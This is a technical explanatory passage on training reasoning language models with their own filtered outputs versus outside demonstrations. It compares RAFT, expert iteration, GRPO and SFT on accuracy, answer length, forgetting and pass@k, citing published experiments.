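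Models that already reason at length have gained little from this method. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own text, cut off at different lengths, and tested it on four math competitions:

| Length of training text | Average accuracy | Average length of answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.0% | 18,624 |
| 128 tokens | 34.5% | 20,315 |
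| 256 tokens | 38.1% | 21,445 |
| 512 tokens | 35.7% | 21,239 |
| 1,024 tokens | 35.3% | 22,380 |
| 2,048 tokens | 32.7% | 23,005 |

The best result came from training on only the first 256 tokens of each response, a tiny part of what the model writes in use. More than half of the gain came from a single competition, so it may be partly luck. Accuracy declined when the training text was longer than 256 tokens, and with 2,048 tokens the model wrote longer answers than before training but got fewer right. If the student fell short only because it lacked practice on its own text, longer training text should have helped more.

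## Training on a model's own filtered outputs, and where outside demonstrations do better

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can score the student's text. A developer who has only a program for checking answers can still train a model on its own text, using the ordinary SFT loss. Filtered self-training repeats three steps:

1. Have the current model write several solutions to each problem.
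2. Keep the solutions whose final answers are correct.
3. Fine-tune the model on them as if they were demonstrations.

Training on a model's own filtered outputs is also called rejection sampling, RAFT or expert iteration. STaR, which taught Gemini little about correcting itself, is another version. The method looks like imitation, but it is also the simplest form of reinforcement learning.

### The filter as a reward

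For a problem $x$, let $r$ be 1 if a solution $y$ is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a correct solution. Reinforcement learning raises $p$ by following its gradient. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, that gradient is

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = p\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big|\,r=1\big]$$

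The last expectation is the SFT gradient on the model's correct solutions. Both methods therefore push the model in the same direction on each problem. If the trainer keeps every correct solution, each problem also gets the same weight under both methods, because a problem that the model solves twice as often contributes twice as many solutions. The match is exact only for the first update after sampling, because later updates use solutions from an older policy.

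Filtered self-training therefore still optimizes for outcomes, even though Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, describe their version as "reward-free". The filter acts as the reward, because the model learns to write whatever passes it. In the primes problem, the list 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17, 19 wrongly includes 9 and leaves out 2 and 7, but it still adds up to the correct answer, 77. A filter that checks only the final number would keep this solution for the model to copy.

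*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, of all the distributions that contain only correct solutions, the one produced by filtering a model's own outputs has the smallest KL divergence from that model. Suppose a model adds the primes in order 40% of the time, adds them in pairs 10% of the time, and gets the sum wrong otherwise. After filtering, 80% of the solutions add the primes in order and 20% add them in pairs, and the KL from this distribution to the model is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A demonstrator who always adds in pairs is just as accurate, but the KL from the demonstrator's distribution to the model is $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

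### What the wrong answers add

Filtered self-training discards failed attempts. GRPO uses them by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, which gives wrong answers a negative weight. On average, subtracting the average reward doesn't change the direction of the update on a problem, because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. It does change the update computed from a small number of samples.

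Suppose a model always solves the primes problem and uses each of the two methods half the time. In a group of four solutions, the methods split evenly only 37.5% of the time. Otherwise, filtered self-training makes the method that appeared more often more likely, and the next group is sampled from the updated model. Over many rounds, the model can lose one of two equally good methods by chance. GRPO gives all four solutions a weight of zero, so the model doesn't change.

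Early comparisons found no disadvantage in leaving out the wrong answers. In March 2024, Havrilla, Du and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on GSM8K's math word problems (*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*). Their version of expert iteration sampled 96 solutions to each problem, removed wrong and duplicate ones, and retrained the original pretrained model on the rest. After two rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 48% of the test problems, compared with 41% after SFT on human solutions and 44% after PPO with the same kind of reward. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 53% with expert iteration, 48% with SFT and 51% with PPO. Expert iteration used about ten times as many samples as PPO, though both took about a day. PPO depends heavily on its settings, as Xu and colleagues found with programming problems, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence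 that the simpler method is better.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, made a more careful comparison, in which they tuned each algorithm separately. In every round, the model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 math problems. The scores are average accuracies on three math benchmarks:

| Algorithm | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
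|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE, with rewards of 1 and −1 | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT is plain filtered self-training. RAFT++ adjusts for how the model changes during a round, after it has written the solutions. It weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model wrote it, and stops raising tokens whose probability has already risen a lot. This improved accuracy by 3.8 points for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama. Moving from RAFT++ to GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers, added only 0.2 and 0.8 points, so the adjustment mattered more than learning from wrong answers. Part of its benefit may come from limiting the size of the updates, because Xiong and colleagues found that the weighting without this limit made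 RAFT worse.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed down as its solutions became less varied. We would expect this if chance differences between samples build up. Training on wrong answers could also hurt performance. In the Llama experiments, REINFORCE improved most when the researchers removed problems on which all four attempts had failed. GRPO ignores these problems automatically.

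### On-policy SFT for shorter reasoning

Zhao, Chen and colleagues used filtered self-training to shorten the reasoning of two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They kept only solutions that were correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while its accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model's average answer shrank from 8,199 tokens to 2,454, and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%.

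ThinkPrune, a GRPO-based method, rewards the same thing that filtered self-training selects for, a correct answer within a length limit. It did worse on both models, with 56.8% accuracy at 2,806 tokens for the smaller one and 69.7% at 4,188 for the larger one. This may be because GRPO penalizes a correct solution that runs slightly over the limit as much as a wrong one, whereas filtered self-training only leaves it out of the training data.

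To test how much fresh data mattered, Zhao and colleagues compared two schedules with the same loss and filter. In the standard version, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote new solutions for every update. In the other, it wrote enough solutions for 50 updates at once, trained on them for one pass, and repeated the process seven times. On the MATH benchmark, the second version shortened answers only modestly and lost substantial accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that on-policy data are the main reason their method works.

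The model wrote its own training text in both versions, so the comparison concerns the text's age rather than its source. Age may not explain the whole drop, because Havrilla and colleagues trained on much larger batches of old samples and still improved their models.

### Forgetting

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can damage abilities it already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If on-policy training causes less damage, a model trained by reinforcement learning could end up more capable overall than one trained by imitation, even when both are equally good at the new task.

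In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models, each on one of three tasks: following instructions (tested with IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on math problems and two sets of safety questions. The SFT data were correct responses from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. In each cell of the table, the first number is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the task the model was trained for, and the second is the average change on the other tests.

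| Model and training | Countdown | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | +25.5 / −36.4 | +11.1 / −38.5 | +25.2 / −27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | +7.5 / +0.8 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +17.8 / −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | +60.4 / +0.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | +10.4 / −29.2 | +9.4 / −14.6 | +24.2 / −5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | +11.9 / +0.1 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 |
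| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | +29.2 / +0.3 | +8.4 / −0.2 | +17.0 / −0.2 |

REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 is essentially filtered self-training on fresh samples. Like GRPO, it caused little forgetting, so a model doesn't have to learn from its wrong answers to keep its old abilities. But GRPO led to far more learning on Countdown, where Llama gained 60.4 points with GRPO and 7.5 with REINFORCE. The gap was much smaller in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, so how much a model loses by ignoring its wrong answers seems to depend on the task.

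The KL penalty in reinforcement learning isn't the main explanation for the difference in forgetting. When Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the results hardly changed, except for the Llama models trained on IFEval.

Training a model on its own text reduces forgetting mainly when that text is recent. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models for two passes on correct answers that the models had written before training. After training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on the other tasks with its own text and 28.9 with a larger model's text. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points with its own text and 11.9 with the larger model's. With GRPO, neither model lost more than 0.5 points. On IFEval, a model's own text caused less forgetting than the larger model's. When the researchers had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass, most of the forgetting disappeared.

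Some of the decline Chen and colleagues measured may reflect a change of habits rather than lost knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval's general requests fell from 41.6% to zero. After reinforcement learning on the same task, it was 42.0%. SFT on arithmetic is unlikely to have erased everything the model knew about answering questions. More likely, it led the model to treat every request like a Countdown puzzle.

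SFT causes forgetting even though forward KL penalizes a student for leaving things out, because the penalty covers only what the demonstrations contain, and demonstrations of a new task contain nothing from the old ones. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that forgetting also depends on the shape of the policy. When they represented the policy as a single bell curve, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL. When the policy had separate curves for old and new tasks, reverse KL moved the new one and left the old one largely intact. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was very far from anything the policy already did.

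### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared SFT and reinforcement learning across many training settings, because a badly chosen learning rate can make either method appear to cause forgetting. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and the use of software tools, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As the models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning (GRPO) but fell substantially with SFT.

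They attribute this to how far training moves the model, and they tested the explanation in a small experiment with images. They trained a simple network to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting by how well the network still recognized pictures of clothing. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. In the language models, it explained 71%.

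Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started because it reweights answers the model already gives. An outside demonstrator may use a different convention, such as answering 0 for every even digit, and the model has to change more to copy it.

If distance from the original network is what matters, SFT should do as well as reinforcement learning when its demonstrations are close enough. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by calculating the correct labels that required the smallest change from the original network. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. Fresh samples from the model are therefore one way to find a nearby solution, but a trainer who already has one can train the model to copy it.

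KL distance doesn't fully explain forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across their experiments. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on MMLU, using its own text produced a smaller KL than using the larger model's text (39.3 versus 48.4), but more forgetting.

Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer a broad set of chat prompts and then fine-tuned it on its own unfiltered answers. At the start, the data's KL divergence from the model is zero, and so is the average SFT gradient. Even so, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution by chance, so the first update moves the model a little and the remaining answers become off-policy. The example with two ways of adding the primes shows the same kind of drift.

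### When a stronger model writes the solutions

In these experiments, training on the model's own recent text worked better, but DeepSeek found the opposite when the alternative was text by a much stronger model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two copies of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. One went through large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The other learned by SFT from solutions that R1 had written, and it did better on every benchmark in the comparison.

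DeepSeek trained a family of students this way on about 800,000 samples from R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The students with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model with the same base as R1, scored 39.2%. None of the students went through reinforcement learning of their own at this stage.

The copy trained on R1's solutions beat the copy that practiced on its own attempts, which we wouldn't expect if learning from one's own text were the main advantage of reinforcement learning. But R1 is about 20 times as large as the 32-billion-parameter student, and its solutions contained methods that reinforcement learning had already found and refined. The result shows that good outside solutions can help more than on-policy practice, but leaves open whether off-policy text is just as good when the two sources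 are equally skilled.

### What the learner never writes

On-policy data can't contain a solution that the learner never produces. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 10,000 attempts. If it makes eight attempts per batch, only about one batch in 1,250 contains a correct solution to learn from. On average, training moves the model only slightly toward such a rare solution, as in Tajwar and colleagues' comparison of forward and reverse KL. A demonstration supplies the solution every time, though SFT can still fail if the student learns only to reproduce the demonstration's wording.

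*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limit applies in practice. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt solves the problem at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

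For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 2% of the time. Given 256 attempts at each problem, it would have a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once. If training raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero, average accuracy rises from 2% to 45%, but the model can solve only one of the problems, however often it tries.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in math, programming and questions about images. The trained models were more accurate with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. As training continued, accuracy on the first attempt rose, but the model could solve fewer problems in 256 attempts.

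With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read all the correct-looking solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The result was similar in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The trained models' solutions were also fairly probable under the base models, which suggests that training had mostly selected among solutions the base models could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, increased the range of problems a student could solve.

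### Replies to the argument

Whether a solution is "already there" depends on how many attempts we allow. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of tries. Their base models needed at most about 1,000. But someone who can't check the answers needs a model that is right far more often than once in 1,000 attempts, and would find one that is right nine times in ten useful. Reinforcement learning can therefore close much of the capability gap, which people usually measure by average accuracy, without teaching a model to solve any new problems.

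Fine-tuning on fixed demonstrations can also narrow the range of solutions a model produces. Havrilla and colleagues found that after two passes through the human solutions, a Llama 2 model solved 76% of GSM8K problems at least once in 96 attempts. After four passes it solved only 72% and produced fewer distinct solutions. Applying PPO to the two-pass model raised the figure to 80%, so reinforcement learning does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. The gain was only 4 points, though, and Havrilla and colleagues conclude that their models explored little beyond what they could already do.

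*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. This might work for a problem that needs three unusual steps, each of which the model takes 1% of the time. The model takes all three once in a million attempts, so 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail. But if easier problems need only one of the steps, 1,000 attempts at each will produce about 10 successes to learn from. Once practice has raised every step to 50%, the model solves the original problem one time in eight. The model's own samples still limit what it can learn at any moment, but as it improves, it can learn from harder problems.

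Yue and colleagues attribute the weakness they found to current methods, not to reinforcement learning itself. They expect longer training, better exploration and tasks with many turns to help. Their main math experiments applied reinforcement learning directly to base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results don't settle what models could learn from much larger training runs.

### Combining outside data with the learner's own

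The experiments of Havrilla and colleagues show how much a model can gain from outside demonstrations, from practice on its own attempts, and from one followed by the other. These are shares of GSM8K problems solved on the first attempt, for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters:

| Training on own attempts | Without human solutions | With human solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% / 3% | 41% / 48% |
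| Expert iteration | 31% / 40% | 48% / 53% |
| PPO | 32% / 41% | 44% / 51% |

Training only on their own solutions brought large gains, but it left both models below the level they reached by training on human solutions. Training on their own solutions after the human ones added another 3 to 7 points. The models didn't need many passes through the human solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 43% when it started PPO after two passes, compared with 44% after four, and the two-pass version solved more problems when each version had 96 attempts.

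DeepSeek combined the two sources in R1. Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. It reasoned well, but its outputs mixed languages and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek started with a small set of demonstrations, then alternated reinforcement learning with SFT on filtered solutions. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%, but the gains were larger on the LiveCodeBench programming test, from 50.0% to 65.9%, and in AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, from 24.7% to 87.6%. DeepSeek changed several parts of the training at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the outside data.

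A trainer can have the model put outside text into its own words instead of adding that text directly to the training data. In STaR, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, the model receives the correct answer to a problem it has failed and then writes the reasoning. This brings in outside information while keeping the text close to what the model would normally write. But a model that knows the answer is 77 might invent reasons for it, as with the list that contains 9, and a filter on the final answer would not catch this.

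Thinking Machines used both approaches to teach Qwen3-8B about their company. The outside data were internal documents, and the learner's own data were its answers to general chat prompts. They measured what the model knew about the company and how well it followed instructions:

| Training | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% the model's own chat answers | 36% | 79% |
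| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on the model's own chat answers preserved most of its ability to follow instructions, though no mixture preserved all of it. Answers to the same prompts from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved less. The final step used the original Qwen3-8B, before its training on the documents, as the teacher. This step restored most of what the student had lost, and the student also answered more questions about the company correctly. The new facts still had to come from the documents, since neither the student nor the teacher could have generated them beforehand.
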